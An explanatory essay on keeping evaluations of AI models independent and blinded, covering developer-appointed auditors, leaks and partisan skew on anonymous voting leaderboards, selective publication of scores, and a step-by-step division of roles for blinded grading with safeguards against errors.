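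In mid-October, while METR was still assessing the speed-up, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, since Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic says that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. The auditors in Gujarat were paid from a shared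 pool.

Under the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test those models, in addition to testing them in-house. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early and found nobody suitable. They must justify their choice of evaluator, or the lack of one, to the EU's AI Office. But the developer still appoints the evaluator, so the code leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

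### Anonymous public voting

On a public voting site such as Arena, developers don't choose the judges, because any visitor can vote and no developer pays the voters. The site also keeps the list of identities.

The models' identities can still leak. Bansal and Maini note that a voter can ask the models who they are before asking the real question. A site can discard conversations in which a model names itself, but a trained classifier can still identify a model by its style almost every time. A developer's staff also know how their unreleased model writes, so they could recognize it under a codename.

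A few partisan voters can matter when two models are closely matched. Suppose the models are equally good, and 5% of voters recognise one of them and always vote for it. That model then wins 52.5% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 17 points on the usual scale. Partisans for the other model might cancel them out, but only if there are as many. The people who run the site also know little about who the voters are or whether they can tell a correct medical answer from a pleasant one.

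Anonymous voting doesn't stop a developer from choosing what to publish, either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a developer can enter many versions and reveal only the best score, part of that score is luck. A site could prevent this by publishing every result, or by scoring the chosen version again using only new votes.

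### Who does what

A full arrangement for the company's medical model would divide the work like this:

| Role | Who could fill it | What they do | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointer | A hospital group or a regulator | Draws the judge at random from a list of qualified candidates, and pays a fixed fee from a shared fund | Which code belongs to which model |
| Generator's operator | The company's engineers, and the rival's | Run each model on the same questions | The verdicts |
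| Coder | A script, run by someone outside both companies | Removes signatures and gives every answer a random code | The verdicts |
| Keeper of the list | A person with no other role | Stores the list that links codes to models | The answers and the verdicts |
| Judge | Physicians or an unrelated LLM | Grades the coded answers from a blinded prompt | Names, launch plans and other judges' verdicts |
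| Analyst | A statistician | Combines the verdicts by a rule fixed in advance | The models' names, until the analysis is complete |

The coder has seen the names, so they should delete their copy of the list once the keeper has it. The appointer should also approve the questions and the prompt. The company can suggest these because it knows its model best, but the rival can suggest them too.

The keeper opens the list in stages:

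1. The judge hands in every verdict, and the analyst saves them and decides which answers to exclude.
2. The keeper tells the analyst which codes belong together, but calls the models X and Y.
3. The analyst runs the calculation and sends the result to the appointer.
4. The keeper reveals which model is X.
5. The appointer publishes the result, whichever model won.

The second stage is necessary because every answer has its own code, and the analyst can't calculate an average without knowing which answers came from the same model. The analyst still can't favour the company, because X might be either model.

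There has to be an exception for emergencies. If a judge reads an answer that could kill a patient and the model is already in use, the keeper should look up only that answer's code, warn the developer, and record the time and the reason.

The appointer should also pay for re-checks. As in Gujarat, someone who can never win the main contract could re-grade a random 20% of the answers without the first judge knowing which ones.

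### A version for a small team

Three people can do most of this. The first runs the models and a script that codes the answers, then emails the list of identities to a colleague on another project. The second gives the coded answers to the judge. The third writes the analysis before any verdicts arrive and runs it with the models still labelled X and Y. The colleague reveals the names only after the third person has sent round the result.

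A developer working alone can have the script save the list in an encrypted file and send the password to a friend. This guards against wishful thinking but not cheating, because the developer could rerun the whole test and keep the better result. The developer should therefore list every set-up they tried, including abandoned ones.

Two other precautions take very little effort. The team can write down three or four acceptable judges and roll a die to choose one. It can also ask an outside expert to re-mark 40 random answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge was wrong on 5% of answers, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one error.

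### The case against full separation

Outsiders may not know which weaknesses to test for, and a review based on documents can only be as good as the documents. METR could judge Anthropic's monitoring better than the public could because the company had shown it more. But close access is also risky, because research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Duflo and colleagues' own study, however, auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the client assigned and paid them. An evaluator could work inside a developer's offices under the same arrangement.

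Outside reviewers sometimes spot mistakes that insiders miss in their own evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the company's own case inadequate, but other evidence led it to accept the report's conclusion that the risk was very low.

A more serious objection is that secrecy can hide errors. If two columns in the keeper's list are swapped, the weaker model wins, and nobody working with the codes could notice. A simple safeguard is to mix in ten answers with deliberate, obvious mistakes and list them as coming from a third model, Z. If Z has high marks when the keeper opens the list, either the list or the judge is wrong.

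Secrecy about the evidence is harder to deal with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR, whose report on Anthropic fell well short of this because of the redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

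The two kinds of secrecy need different rules. The list of identities needs to stay secret only until the verdicts are in. Publishing it after that does no harm and lets others repeat the analysis. Trade secrets may have to stay hidden for longer, but the evaluator should at least be free to say that something is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it, as METR was. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they can tell how much they are taking on trust.
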